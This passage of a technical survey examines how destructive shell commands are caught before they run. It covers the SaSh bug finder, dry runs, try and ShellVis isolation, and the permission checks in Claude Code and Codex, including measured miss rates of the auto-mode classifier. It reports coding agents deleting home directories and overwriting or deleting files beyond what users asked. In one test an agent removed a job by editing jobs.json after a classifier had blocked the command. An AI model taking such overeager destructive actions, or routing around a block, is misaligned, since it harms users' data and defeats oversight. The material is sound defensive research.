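Better evidence comes from scripts that played no part in SaSh's design. In the weeks before submitting their paper, Lazarek and colleagues ran SaSh on open-source projects and confirmed 70 previously unknown bugs in 44 of them, including PyTorch, Kubernetes and Next.js. They sent the maintainers a fix for each bug, and the maintainers had accepted 27 of the fixes when the paper was written.

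Some of these bugs could delete the wrong files. For example, the build scripts of the P4 compiler, which is used for programming network equipment, have cleanup commands with unquoted paths that could split into extra deletion targets. Many others only stop a script from working. In one demonstration project, a misspelled variable name keeps the uninstaller from cleaning up.

This result shows that SaSh's eight categories occur outside the original collection. It doesn't show an advantage over ShellCheck, because the researchers didn't report running ShellCheck on the same projects, and ShellCheck's SC2086 rule is meant to flag unquoted paths. They also don't say how many of SaSh's warnings they discarded before arriving at 70.

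### Commands from coding agents

Most of the 61 test cases are scripts that people wrote, but six are commands of one to four lines from Claude Code. SaSh found all eight bugs in them and needed at most 0.12 seconds for each case:

| What the command did | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Deleted the home directory, in the case of the folder named `~` | 2 of 2 |
| Deleted the home directory, in the case of the list ending in `~/` | 1 of 1 |
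| Ran `rm -rf *` after a failed `cd` | 1 of 1 |
| Deleted the only copy of a file during a cleanup | 2 of 2 |
| Deleted a project's cache | 1 of 1 |
| Overwrote a file because of a mistyped redirection | 1 of 1 |

At this speed, a harness could run SaSh before every command without a noticeable delay. But all six cases come from reports of accidents. A test for agents would also need thousands of harmless commands, to measure how often SaSh interrupts them. It would also need commands that rely on `git`, `docker` or a project's own programs.

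### Two bugs in debootstrap

SaSh missed only one bug, which was in debootstrap, a script that installs a basic Debian Linux system into a folder of an existing system. The collection contains two debootstrap bugs, both involving the flag `--print-debs`, which prints a list of packages.

In a bug from 2005, if a user ran the script with this flag but didn't name a target folder, the script chose the current directory as the target and deleted it at the end. The user who reported the bug lost his home directory. The script is 518 lines long, and 276 lines separate the faulty assignment from the `rm` command, including a loop with 20 branches that handles the script's arguments. SaSh found the bug in less than 30 seconds with its first pass through risky code, but without that pass it got stuck in the loop and didn't find the bug within an hour.

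In the bug that SaSh missed, the user names a folder, and the script prints the list and then deletes that folder. The simulated run contains no inconsistency, because many correct scripts delete a folder that the user names. The deletion is wrong only because someone who asks for a list doesn't expect to lose a folder. Lazarek and colleagues could have made SaSh treat every path in a script's arguments as critical, but decided against it because it would produce too many needless warnings.

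While a script runs, the harness could use information that the script's text lacks, such as which folders existed before it started. The harness could require approval before the script deletes any of those folders. This would catch the two debootstrap bugs while still letting scripts remove their own temporary folders. It would also interrupt `make clean`, so the harness would need a list of folders, such as `build`, that a project's scripts may delete without approval.

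### Checking for critical paths

ShellCheck's SC2114 and SC2115 and SaSh's deletion check all depend on a set of critical paths. Comparing a target with such a list sounds simple, but equality isn't enough. If the list contains `/home/ana`, the check should give these results:

| Target of `rm -r` | Threatens `/home/ana`? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana` | Yes | The paths are equal |
| `/home` | Yes | The target contains the critical path |
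| Every match of `/home/ana/*` | Yes | Only hidden items would remain |
| `/home/ana/tmp` | No | Only one folder inside would disappear |

The command in the third row is hard to detect after expansion, because `rm` receives a list of ordinary folders such as `/home/ana/photos`. A checker can match the pattern in the command's text, or compare the targets with the directory's contents to detect that `rm` would delete almost everything there.

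Exceptions to the list can also cause missed warnings. Up to version 0.4.6, programmers could mark an `rm` command as deliberate by adding `--`, and ShellCheck would ignore it. But `--` also stops `rm` from treating file names that begin with a hyphen as options, so a careful programmer could turn the check off by accident. Later versions check these commands too.

A fixed list of paths covers places that matter on every machine, so it leaves out a company's database folder and the only copy of a student's thesis. Adding each project folder to the list would protect the project as a whole, but not individual valuable files inside it.

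### From finding bugs to giving permission

SaSh's silence doesn't mean that a command is safe, because SaSh assumes that commands succeed and that unknown programs change nothing.

Even when SaSh has a specification for every program in a script, its rule leaves a gap. For each route to a command, there are three possible findings, and a permission check should respond differently to the middle one:

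| Finding | SaSh | Permission check |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is certain: `P ∧ A` can't be true | Warns | Blocks |
| Harm is possible: both `P ∧ A` and `P ∧ ¬A` can be true | Silent | Looks up the missing values or asks |
| Harm is impossible: `P ∧ ¬A` can't be true | Silent | Allows |

The symbol `¬` means "not". Harm is possible with `rm -r "$1"` because `$1` could be `build` or `/home`. A harness can often move such a case out of the middle row by looking up the variable's value.

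SaSh reached its 60-second limit on 11 of the 61 test cases and reported what it had found by then. These partial results included the known bug in ten of the 11 cases. But a permission check can't approve a script after exploring only some of its routes, and has to treat the rest as unknown.

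## Can a dry run list the targets?

ShellCheck and SaSh can warn about a deletion, but neither lists the files that would disappear. A dry run, a mode in which a program reports what it would do without doing it, often can. `rm` has no such mode. A harness can also get a preview from a plan, a substituted command or a trial on an isolated copy of the files:

| Preview | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
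| Built-in dry run | `git clean -n` | Covers only what the program's developers chose to report |
| Plan for a remote system | `terraform plan -destroy` | Leaves out what the remote system deletes by itself |
| Substituted listing | `find . -name '*.tmp' -print`, with `-print` in place of `-delete` | Shows names, not effects |
| Isolated trial | `try sh clean.sh` | Isolates files better than anything else |

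Any of these previews can be out of date by the time the real command runs, just like a list of wildcard matches.

### `git clean` with different flags

A preview is valid only for the flags it was made with. Apart from the files that Git tracks, Ana's project contains four items. Git has instructions to ignore two of them:

```
notes.txt
drafts/       (two letters)
.env          (ignored)
build/        (ignored)
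```

According to Git's manual, `git clean` normally doesn't enter untracked folders or remove ignored files. The flag `-d` adds the folders and `-x` adds the ignored files:

| Preview | Items listed | Matching deletion |
|---|---|---|
| `git clean -n` | `notes.txt` | `git clean -f` |
| `git clean -nd` | `notes.txt`, `drafts/` | `git clean -fd` |
| `git clean -nx` | `notes.txt`, `.env` | `git clean -fx` |
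| `git clean -ndx` | All four | `git clean -fdx` |

If an agent previews with `git clean -n`, sees only `notes.txt`, and then runs `git clean -fdx`, the second command also deletes Ana's letters and the passwords in `.env`. `git clean -n drafts` does list the folder without `-d`, because that flag has no effect when the command names a path. According to an older edition of Git's manual, Git removes an untracked folder with its own repository only if the user gives `-f` twice, so a preview without the second `-f` leaves it out.

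The safest way to build the preview is to add `-n` to the exact command the agent proposes. `git clean -fdx -n` deletes nothing, despite the `-f`. But a harness can't do this with every program, because `-n` often means something else:

- `cp -n a b` copies `a` unless `b` already exists.
- `git commit -n` makes the commit and skips two of the hooks.
- `sed -i -n 's/a/b/' notes.txt` empties the file, because `-n` tells `sed` not to print any lines and `-i` saves what it prints.

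The harness therefore needs a command specification that includes the dry-run flag.

### What built-in dry runs leave out

A built-in dry run uses the program's own rules for choosing targets, so it usually identifies the right ones. Its output may still be incomplete or hard to interpret.

`rsync -an --delete a/ b/` prints nothing, even if the real command would delete a thousand files, because rsync lists its changes only with a flag such as `-v` or `-i`. An agent could take the empty output to mean that nothing would be deleted.

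On Debian and Ubuntu, `apt -s remove python3` lists every package that `apt` would remove along with `python3`. It doesn't list the files in those packages or run the packages' scripts for stopping services and cleaning up.

In PowerShell, many built-in commands accept `-WhatIf` as a dry-run flag. `Remove-Item build -Recurse -WhatIf` names the folder but not its contents. On Windows, `rm` is a PowerShell alias for `Remove-Item`, so it has a dry run there. A PowerShell function can support `-WhatIf` and pass it on to the built-in commands it uses, but an ordinary program that the function calls, such as `git.exe`, runs for real unless the function's author prevents it.

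`make -n` still runs recipe lines that contain `$(MAKE)`, even if they don't start a second `make`. Smith (2010), in *-n option not working under selected circumstances*, replied to a user whose Makefile contained this rule:

```
t1 :
	rm -f ./mom && touch ./mom && echo "$(MAKE)"
```

The line only prints the value of `$(MAKE)`, but `make -n t1` still deletes and recreates `mom`. Smith answered that the manual documents this behaviour and that the mistake was in the Makefile. The short manual page was less clear. It described `-n` only as not executing commands "except in certain circumstances". On a GNU mailing list in 2022, a contributor proposed adding that the entire line runs and that users should expect side effects from output redirection. For example, previewing `$(MAKE) -C docs clean > clean.log` with `make -n` overwrites `clean.log`.

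### Plans for remote systems

`terraform plan` reads the state file, queries the cloud provider about each resource recorded there, and compares the results with the configuration. `terraform plan -destroy` lists what `terraform destroy` would delete, which in the DataTalks.Club accident would have included the production database.

The plan wouldn't have listed the database's automatic snapshots as separate targets, because AWS managed them and Terraform had no record of them. A plan also can't show every reason a command might fail. For example, it can list a database for deletion even though AWS will refuse because deletion protection is on.

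`terraform plan -out` saves the plan to a file, and `terraform apply` can then carry out that plan instead of making a new one. `terraform apply` rejects the saved plan if the state file has changed in the meantime, but this check doesn't detect changes someone made directly in the cloud. Planning can also have side effects, because a configuration can use Terraform's `external` data source to start a local program.

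Kubernetes has two kinds of dry run. With `--dry-run=client`, `kubectl` prints the change it would send to the cluster but doesn't send it. With `--dry-run=server`, the cluster checks the request, including the user's permissions, but doesn't store the result. The server version is more accurate. In client mode, `kubectl delete pod web` can report a deletion even if no pod has that name.

Neither version shows everything that follows from a deletion:

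```
kubectl delete namespace shop --dry-run=server
```

A dry run of `kubectl delete namespace shop` reports only the namespace. The real command also deletes every pod, service and stored password in it, but Kubernetes does this after accepting the delete request, so the dry run doesn't list them. To get the full list, a checker has to query the namespace's contents separately. A `kubectl` dry run also uses whichever cluster is selected, so a preview against the wrong cluster can look normal.

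### Replacing the action with a listing

The simplest substitution is to put `echo` in front of a command. The shell expands the arguments, and `echo` prints them. This works for `echo rm -r build/*`, but `echo` replaces only the one program that follows it:

| Intended preview | What happens |
|---|---|
| `echo sort names.txt > report.txt` | Overwrites `report.txt` with the words `sort names.txt` |
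| `echo cat old.txt \| xargs rm` | Deletes `old.txt` itself instead of the files it lists |
| `echo cd build && rm -rf *` | Deletes everything visible in the current directory |
| `echo rm "$(./next.sh)"` | Runs `next.sh` |

`echo` also doesn't show where one argument ends and the next begins. If `X` holds `my path`, both `echo rm $X` and `echo rm "$X"` print `rm my path`, although `rm $X` has two targets and `rm "$X"` has one. `printf '<%s>\n' rm $X` shows the difference by printing each argument on its own line between angle brackets.

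Even a correct argument list doesn't show what the command will do. `echo mv photo.jpg 2022` prints the same line whether `mv` would move the photo into a folder named `2022` or overwrite another photo with that name.

### How `try` runs a command on a layer over the real files

`try` is a Linux program that runs a real command, holds back its changes to files, and then lets the user accept or reject them. Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, describe four steps:

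1. **Create a layer.** `try` makes an empty folder for changes. OverlayFS, a part of Linux, combines this folder with the real files into a single view.
2. **Run the command in that view.** The command appears to have the whole disk available. It reads the real files, but anything it writes goes into the folder for changes.
3. **List the changes.** `try` goes through the folder and prints each path with a label such as "deleted" or "modified".
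4. **Commit or discard.** The user can apply all the changes, choose some of them, or drop them all.

Suppose that Ana runs `try sh clean.sh` and the script does four things:

| Action of the script | What the layer stores | What a commit does |
|---|---|---|
| Reads `config.yml` | Nothing | Nothing |
| Overwrites `notes.txt` | The new version | Replaces the real `notes.txt` |
| Deletes `build` | A whiteout, a marker that hides `build` | Deletes the real `build` |
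| Creates `out.txt` | The new file | Moves it to the real disk |

`try` doesn't need a specification for the command, so it works with compiled programs and scripts in any language. The paper's example is a cleanup script, written by a language model, that repeats Steam's mistake with `${0%/*}`. When the script runs under `try`, the output begins with `/home (deleted)` and `/etc (deleted)`, and the user can discard the changes.

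Committing gives the user exactly the changes in the list, which running the command a second time might not. But the real files may have changed since the trial started. In the paper's procedure, a commit replaces the real file with the layer's version, so an edit that Ana made to `notes.txt` in the meantime would be lost. If the layer marks `build` as deleted, the commit also deletes files that another program has just added there.

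`try` can also stack one trial on another, which helps when the second command depends on the first. If `two.diff` changes lines that `one.diff` adds, `patch --dry-run < two.diff` fails when `one.diff` has only been previewed, not applied. With `try`, the second trial can start from the stored, uncommitted changes of the first.

### How faithful the trials are

Lamprou and colleagues compared `try` with the built-in dry runs of `git clean`, `patch`, `rename`, `rsync` and `stow`, which manages links to installed software. Both methods reported the same effects for `git clean`, `patch` and `stow`. For `rename`, `try` listed a deleted file and a created file where the built-in mode listed a new name. The results for `rsync` differed because its dry run leaves effects out of the log file when the user gives `--log-file`.

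This is good evidence for programs that change local files, but the five programs are a small sample, and their dry runs cover only the kind of effect that `try` handles best.

A trial can also go differently from the real run. `try` makes the command believe that it is running as the administrator, though it has no extra rights over other users' files. As a result:

- The command can ignore write protection on Ana's own files. A deletion may succeed in the trial and fail in reality.
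- It can't switch to another user or work on files that belong to one, so `try` can't faithfully preview most `sudo` commands.
- Some programs, such as npm, may behave differently because they detect an administrator.

The paper also collects reports from people who use `try`. Some saw in the list of changes that a command had affected the wrong targets, and discarded the changes. For example, a command wrote outside the expected folder, or `chmod +x *` affected every file in a directory. Several students ran whole agent sessions under `try` and inspected the changes before committing them. The reports are anecdotes from colleagues and students, so they don't show how often users overlook a bad change in a long list.

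### ShellVis shows the effects of each line

`try` lists all of a script's changes at the end. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) presents a prototype of the same name that links each change to the line that caused it. Each time the user saves a script in a text editor, the prototype runs it on a simulated layer. A browser window next to the code then shows each command's output, the variables it changed, and the files it added, modified or removed. For a loop, the user can choose which repetition to show with a slider.

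Horowitz and Heer demonstrate ShellVis with a script that sorts photos into folders by year. The line `mv $f $year` should move each photo into a folder such as `2022`, but the folders don't exist yet, so the first photo from 2022 becomes a file named `2022` and the next one overwrites it. Gupta suspected the same kind of loss after his session with Gemini CLI. ShellVis shows that the photo has become a file, while the originals remain safe. After the user adds `mkdir $year`, the display shows the photos going into folders.

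ShellVis uses two layers to separate the effects of each line. Each command writes to the upper layer. ShellVis then records the changes, merges them into the lower layer and empties the upper one for the next command. If two commands write at the same time, ShellVis may attribute a change to the wrong command.

Horowitz and Heer tested ShellVis with seven men who had between 1 and 20 years of experience with shell scripts. One of the four tasks was to check this code, which should delete the folders of users named in a list:

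```
cat users-to-delete.txt | while read LINE; do
  rm -rf "users/$LINE"
done
```

The list contained a blank line, which leaves `LINE` empty and makes the script delete the entire `users` folder. Participants found the problem, and all seven gave the highest rating to the statement that the simulated file system was helpful. Three had earlier described putting `echo` in front of dangerous commands to preview them.

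Programmers in the study liked ShellVis, but the study doesn't show that it prevents more accidents than `echo` or careful reading. There was no comparison group, Horowitz and Heer designed the tasks around ShellVis's features, and they suspect that recruiting through social media attracted people sympathetic to the idea. They didn't test ShellVis with coding assistants. One participant asked for a display of each command after expansion, which ShellVis lacks. This would have helped with quoting mistakes.

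### Effects that the file layer doesn't contain

ShellVis's isolation has a serious gap even for files. It runs on Macs, which don't have the Linux features that `try` uses, and it redirects only relative paths. An absolute path leads to the real file:

| Command in the trial | Under `try` | Under ShellVis |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -r build` | Simulated | Simulated |
| `rm -r ~/tmp` | Simulated | Deletes the real folder |
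| `pkill node` | Finds none of the processes outside the trial | Stops real processes |
| `curl -X POST https://example.com/deploy` | Sends the request, unless the user turns off the network | Sends the request |

In the second row, the tilde expands to an absolute path. Steam's `/*` would also have reached the real files. Since ShellVis runs the script on every save, a half-finished line could delete those files before the user meant to run anything. Horowitz and Heer say the prototype isn't suitable for people who may not know about this limit.

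Protecting processes from signals takes a different kind of isolation than protecting files. `try` gives the command its own list of processes, so `pkill node` can't stop the harness. But the preview is misleading because it shows no effect, even if a real run would stop five processes. Listing the matching processes with `pgrep node` is more useful.

Network requests are the largest gap in `try`. Its README, *Do, or do not. There is no try*, warns that it is "not a full sandbox" and that all network calls are allowed. If a script emails 500 customers and then deletes the mailing list, discarding the trial brings back the list but doesn't unsend the emails. Running the script again would send them twice. Discarding the trial also won't restore a table deleted through a database server on Ana's own machine, because the server was already running before the trial and writes to the real disk.

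The flag `-x` turns off the network, but then `npm install` can't download anything, and the list of changes ends where the program failed. An earlier tool, Mbox, shows network requests, but only after they have been sent. In the example on MIT CSAIL's page, it prints the addresses that a download program contacted, then asks whether to keep the files.

Horowitz and Heer suggest stopping the script before each request and showing it to the user, who could allow it, cancel the run, or type in a made-up reply so the script can continue. They haven't built this. The approach would suit a script with two requests better than an installer with hundreds.

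### Previewing `rm`, and what a preview costs

`rm` has no dry run. `rm -n` is an error, and `rm -v` prints each name while deleting the file, so it isn't a preview either. For a plain `rm` command, a substituted listing is usually enough:

```
printf '<%s>\n' build/* ~/tmp
find build ~/tmp -print
```

The first line shows the arguments that `rm` would receive. The second shows what is under the two folders, including hidden files at the top of `build`, which `rm -r build/*` would not delete. If the deletion is inside an unfamiliar script, running the script with `try` is better, because no one has to find the `rm` command first.

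For the five programs with built-in modes, Lamprou and colleagues found that the built-in dry runs took 0.03 seconds on average and `try` took 0.26 seconds. At that rate, using `try` on each of an agent's 1,000 commands would add a little over four minutes. The relative slowdown is smaller for longer work. With `try`, sorting a file of 10 million lines took 1.1 times as long as without it, and compressing 10,000 small files took 1.8 times as long. Docker with a full copy of the input was slower than `try` in every test. The photo script, which normally takes 0.5 seconds, took 3.5 seconds with ShellVis, mostly because of communication between the script and the ShellVis server, which runs and traces it.

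A trial also does all of the command's work, so previewing a two-hour build takes at least two hours, though committing the result avoids a second run. The built-in modes skip that work and are the better choice when they exist and report the relevant effects.

The attention a user needs to check the results is harder to measure. `try` can list thousands of paths, and an optional module uses a language model to summarise them and point out sensitive folders. The summary is shorter than the list, but it could leave out an important file.

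A preview is most useful when the command can't be undone and its text doesn't specify the targets, as with `git clean -fdx` or an unfamiliar cleanup script. `git status` doesn't need one. A local trial is the wrong method for a command that acts mainly on another machine, because the trial can cause the effect the user wanted to preview.

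## How do coding agents check shell commands before running them?

Most harnesses don't preview a command. They read its text and decide whether to run it, block it or ask the user, usually in five steps:

1. **Parse the line** into commands, arguments and operators.
2. **Split compound commands.** `cd build && make` becomes `cd build` and `make`.
3. **Compare each part with rules** that allow it, forbid it or require approval.
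4. **Check the paths** against the working area, which is normally the project folder.
5. **Ask a person** if the parser can't make sense of the line.

A parser and a shell can parse a line differently, in which case the harness checks a different command from the one that runs. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both follow these steps, but they differ in how they treat a command that no rule covers.

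### Claude Code's permission rules

Claude Code matches the text of a shell command against permission rules, in which an asterisk stands for any characters, including spaces. For example, the rule `Bash(git log *)` covers every `git log` command. Anthropic explains that Claude Code checks "deny" rules first, then "ask" rules, then "allow" rules, and acts on the first match. A user who denies `aws *` therefore can't make an exception for `aws s3 ls`.

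Suppose that Ana has written no rules and uses Manual mode, in which Claude Code asks her before it runs most commands that can change something. Her agent proposes these two lines:

```
find build -name '*.tmp' && find docs -name '*.tmp'
find build -name '*.tmp' && find build -name '*.tmp' -delete
```

| Step | First line | Second line |
|---|---|---|
| Parse and split | Two `find` commands | Two `find` commands |
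| Deny and ask rules | No match | No match |
| Built-in list of read-only commands | Both parts qualify | The second part doesn't, because of `-delete` |
| Result | Runs without a prompt | Asks Ana |

Both results are right, but Claude Code bases them on the flag alone and doesn't look for `.tmp` files, so Ana still has to find out how many files she would lose. An allow rule for `find *` wouldn't remove the prompt, because Claude Code doesn't let such a broad rule approve `-delete` or `-exec`.

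Claude Code also asks for approval if the agent leaves the wildcard unquoted in a harmless search, as in `find build -name *.tmp`. An unquoted wildcard could expand to a flag such as `-delete`, much as `rm *` can pick up a file named `-rf`. That can't happen here because every match ends in `.tmp`, but Claude Code asks whenever an unquoted wildcard follows `find`.

Claude Code also checks some of the paths in a command. For `sort names.txt > report.txt`, it treats writing to `report.txt` as a file edit, and it asks for approval if the path after the `>` starts with a tilde or contains a wildcard. If the agent requests a path that goes through a link or a Windows junction, an allow rule applies only if it matches both the path as written and the file it leads to, while a deny rule applies if it matches either.

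Claude Code's deny and ask rules also apply to commands inside other commands. For example, an ask rule for `git clean` also applies to `echo "$(git clean -f)"`. If Claude Code can't fully parse a command, or the command is longer than 10,000 characters, it asks the user.

Allow rules are weaker because they match a command's text, not what the command will affect. For example, `Bash(rm -r build *)` matches `rm -r build src`, which deletes `src` as well as `build`, even if the rule was meant to allow deletions only inside `build`. Anthropic calls patterns that try to limit a command's arguments "fragile" and warns that a rule isn't a security boundary around a program.

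### Safe commands that don't match

The complaint behind runok, the open-source permission checker, is that matching text interrupts safe commands. Claude Code's documentation contains several examples of how this happens:

- A rule that allows `grep` doesn't cover `xargs -n1 grep pattern`, because Claude Code looks past `xargs` only when it has no flags.
- A rule for `git push` doesn't match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing.
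- Ana can't permanently approve `find . -name '*.tmp' -delete`. Claude Code would read the asterisk in the saved rule as "any text", so it asks every time.

Repeated permission prompts can lead users to write broader rules. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. Many of these rules allow an interpreter such as `python`, which effectively allows almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off.

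### Codex's list of known-safe commands

Codex has a function that decides whether a command is safe enough to run without approval. OpenAI (2025) extended it to compound commands, so that a line joining commands with `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|` counts as safe if each command is known to be safe. This rule is sound as long as the list of safe commands contains only commands that change nothing. It doesn't cover the redirection sign `>`.

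In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) stopped approving `find` automatically if the command contains any of nine options, including `-delete` and `-exec`. With Ana's two lines, Codex gets this far:

| Step | First line | Second line |
|---|---|---|
| Split at `&&` | Two `find` commands | Two `find` commands |
| Known-safe check | Both parts pass | The second part fails |
| Result | Runs without approval | Depends on the sandbox and the approval settings |

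The same month, OpenAI withdrew another change to this check because the new code split commands at every space. Such code splits `find "my files"` into three words instead of two, so it can misjudge any command with a quoted argument.

Users can add their own rules. An example in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* allows `kubectl` when the next word is `get`, `describe` or `logs`. Comparing whole words avoids some of the errors of matching text patterns, but word order still matters. The rule matches `kubectl get pods`, which uses whichever cluster the machine's settings specify. It doesn't match `kubectl --context=test get pods`, even though that command names its cluster, because the word after `kubectl` is a flag.

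When Codex can't safely split a line into separate commands, it applies the rules to the whole line as one command, according to OpenAI. A rule for one of the parts then usually doesn't match. With `codex execpolicy check`, users can test their rules on a command without running it.

A command that fails the known-safe check doesn't always trigger a prompt. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says Codex asks before it edits files outside the workspace or runs a command that needs the network. Ana's second line does neither, so under these settings Codex can delete the `.tmp` files in `build` without asking. Claude Code in Manual mode would ask before running the same line.

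### What a language model adds

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares rules and language models for judging single shell commands. The paper's own checker, also called CARE, scores each command's risk based on its structure, program, paths and known dangerous patterns, and passes only doubtful cases to a language model.

CARE scored 85.6% on F1, a measure that combines the share of dangerous commands caught with the share of warnings that are correct. It flagged 0.91% of harmless commands. Half of the test commands were dangerous, so these two figures imply that CARE caught about three quarters of the dangerous ones. The rules alone scored 85.0% on F1 and took 0.34 milliseconds per command, compared with 17 to 460 milliseconds for checkers based on language models.

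The language model added so little partly because it received only doubtful cases, and partly because it had no more information than the rules did. CARE gives it the command and the rules' results, but not the user's request.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier replaces the user's approval and takes the user's request into account. In one example from Anthropic, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent prepares to delete branches on the shared server. A parser can correctly identify those branches but can't determine whether the user meant only the local ones. In another example, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. The classifier should block both actions because the user hasn't approved those particular targets.

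The classifier has much less information about the machine, because its input leaves out the results of the agent's actions. That input includes the value of `OUT` in `rm -rf "$OUT/"*` only if an earlier message or command contains it. If an agent cancels job `abc123`, the classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent found in a list from one it made up.

Anthropic has started to fill some of these gaps. Before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted work, the classifier now gets the output of `git status`. After Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, Anthropic also gave it more context about the repository. With these and other changes, its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

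### Two stages and their errors

The classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. The second reconsiders the blocked actions with written reasoning. Anthropic measured both on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees and on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
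|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. Because there were so few overeager actions, the true rate behind the 17% could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, by a standard calculation.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history on the server. Predicting the command's targets more accurately wouldn't have prevented that mistake.

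When the classifier blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to step in. A needless block therefore often leads to one extra attempt instead of interrupting the user.

### How the classifier does in other tests

The error rates now affect most users, because auto mode has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic ran a second test with the 1,053 paid testers who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode independently on requests that left the exact target or scope unclear. The results differ widely:

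| Test | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real sessions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, commands shown to testers | 11% of 1,053 | No figure |
| Ji and colleagues, actions that reached the classifier | 70.3% of 91 | 31.9% of 69 |

In the second row, the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and the testers blocked six that the classifier had allowed. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and the testers had less to lose than a developer at work because they weren't working on their own projects.

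Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, however, so the difference may partly reflect which mode they chose for risky work.

Ji and colleagues deliberately made the task harder. In one request, a user wants to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", but the cluster also holds similarly named jobs for other tickets. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent, attempted 253 changes across 128 such requests. The researchers emphasise that their rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which comes from ordinary work.

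The classifier doesn't check file edits inside the project folder. In one example from the test, it blocked a command that would have cancelled the wrong job, but the agent could still remove that job by editing `jobs.json`. If such edits are included, 81.0% of the dangerous actions went ahead. That figure is partly due to the test environment, which kept the cluster's state in project files and sometimes lacked the program an agent would normally use.

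The classifier missed 94.4% of dangerous actions when the request named a single target, and 77.6% when it covered a wide range of targets. Differences between the tasks explain part of this gap, but a command with one wrong name may also look more routine than one with five.

### Two deletions reported by users

Users have reported two deletions in which it is unclear whether a checker could have identified the target by reading the command. GitHub issue 10077, from October 2025, concerns one by Claude Code. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 reportedly mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it.

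In the second case the agent misidentified the directory. Checking the command against a list of critical paths doesn't depend on what the agent believes, so it would have found the target if the command contained `~`, `$HOME` or the full path. If the path was in another variable, such as `BACKUP`, the checker would have needed that variable's value. Claude Code's classifier ignores the agent's explanations, which protects it from a mistaken claim that a folder is temporary. But it also ignores directory listings, which could have shown that the directory held the user's documents.

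Whether a check can tell which files the command in issue 10077 would affect also depends on how the command was written. The check can read the target directly from a full path, as in the tilde deletions, but it needs the working directory to resolve a relative path or a wildcard.

### Isolation when a prediction fails

A sandbox can restrict a command without predicting its effects, because the operating system blocks changes to files outside the project folder and connections to other machines, whatever the command's text. Codex works this way by default. *safecmd*, a Python package that checks commands against a list of allowed ones, comes with the warning that it is "not a replacement for sandboxing".

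Isolation and checking fail on different commands. Suppose that Ana's agent may write only in `/home/ana/project` and has no network access:

| Command | What the text shows | What the sandbox prevents |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf ~/` | The target | The loss of everything outside the project |
| `rm -rf "$OUT/"*`, with `OUT` empty | A possible deletion of the root directory's contents | The loss of everything outside the project |
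| `make clean`, with a faulty Makefile that deletes `src` | Nothing about `src` | Nothing |
| `kubectl delete pod web`, with production selected | The pod but not the cluster | The deletion, because `kubectl` can't reach the cluster |

In the first two rows, Ana still loses her project because it is inside her home directory and `rm` keeps running after the system blocks it from deleting the other files. A sandbox protects the project only if the harness also keeps a copy elsewhere.

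Anthropic describes Claude Code's sandbox as safe but high-maintenance. The user has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. For example, an agent that deploys websites needs access to the server where it could do the most damage.

### Running the command before approving it

A harness can also use isolation to improve the check. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile the project. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. In one project this deletes only `build`, but in another the Makefile also deletes the source code and the Git history. A checker that reads only the command has to give the same answer for both projects.

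Their system, Caper, handles each command as follows:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network off, and holds back the output.
3. It reduces the record of system calls to a short report of changed files, attempted connections and reads of passwords or keys.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's request.
5. Caper keeps the result, or restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

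Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a script, Makefile or compiled program secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. They varied the information that the language model received:

| Information for the language model | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No check at all | 71.6% | None |
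| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with effects predicted from the files | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Giving the model predicted effects prevented about as much harm as giving it observed effects, with a difference of four tasks. But with predictions, the model's judgments were uncertain, and it also blocked most of the harmless tasks paired with the harmful ones. Giving it observed effects eliminated nearly all of these false positives.

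The report also helped the agent recover. In one task, a compiled deployment program replaced the contents of `src/app.js` with a comment. Caper blocked the command because the report showed the change, and the agent then copied the files to their destination itself.

The checkers that read only text did poorly on these tasks. Harm occurred in 69.6% of them with CARE and in 62.7% with Claude Code's auto mode, although Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the second figure doesn't measure Anthropic's own classifier. The tasks also favour Caper, because the researchers designed them so that the command's text wouldn't reveal the harm. The gap was smaller on SABER, a benchmark with more varied dangers, where 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no check.

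Caper's median approval time was 3.2 seconds, and the sandbox added about half a second to each command it allowed. As with any trial, the report covers only one run and omits changes on other machines, though it lists attempted connections.
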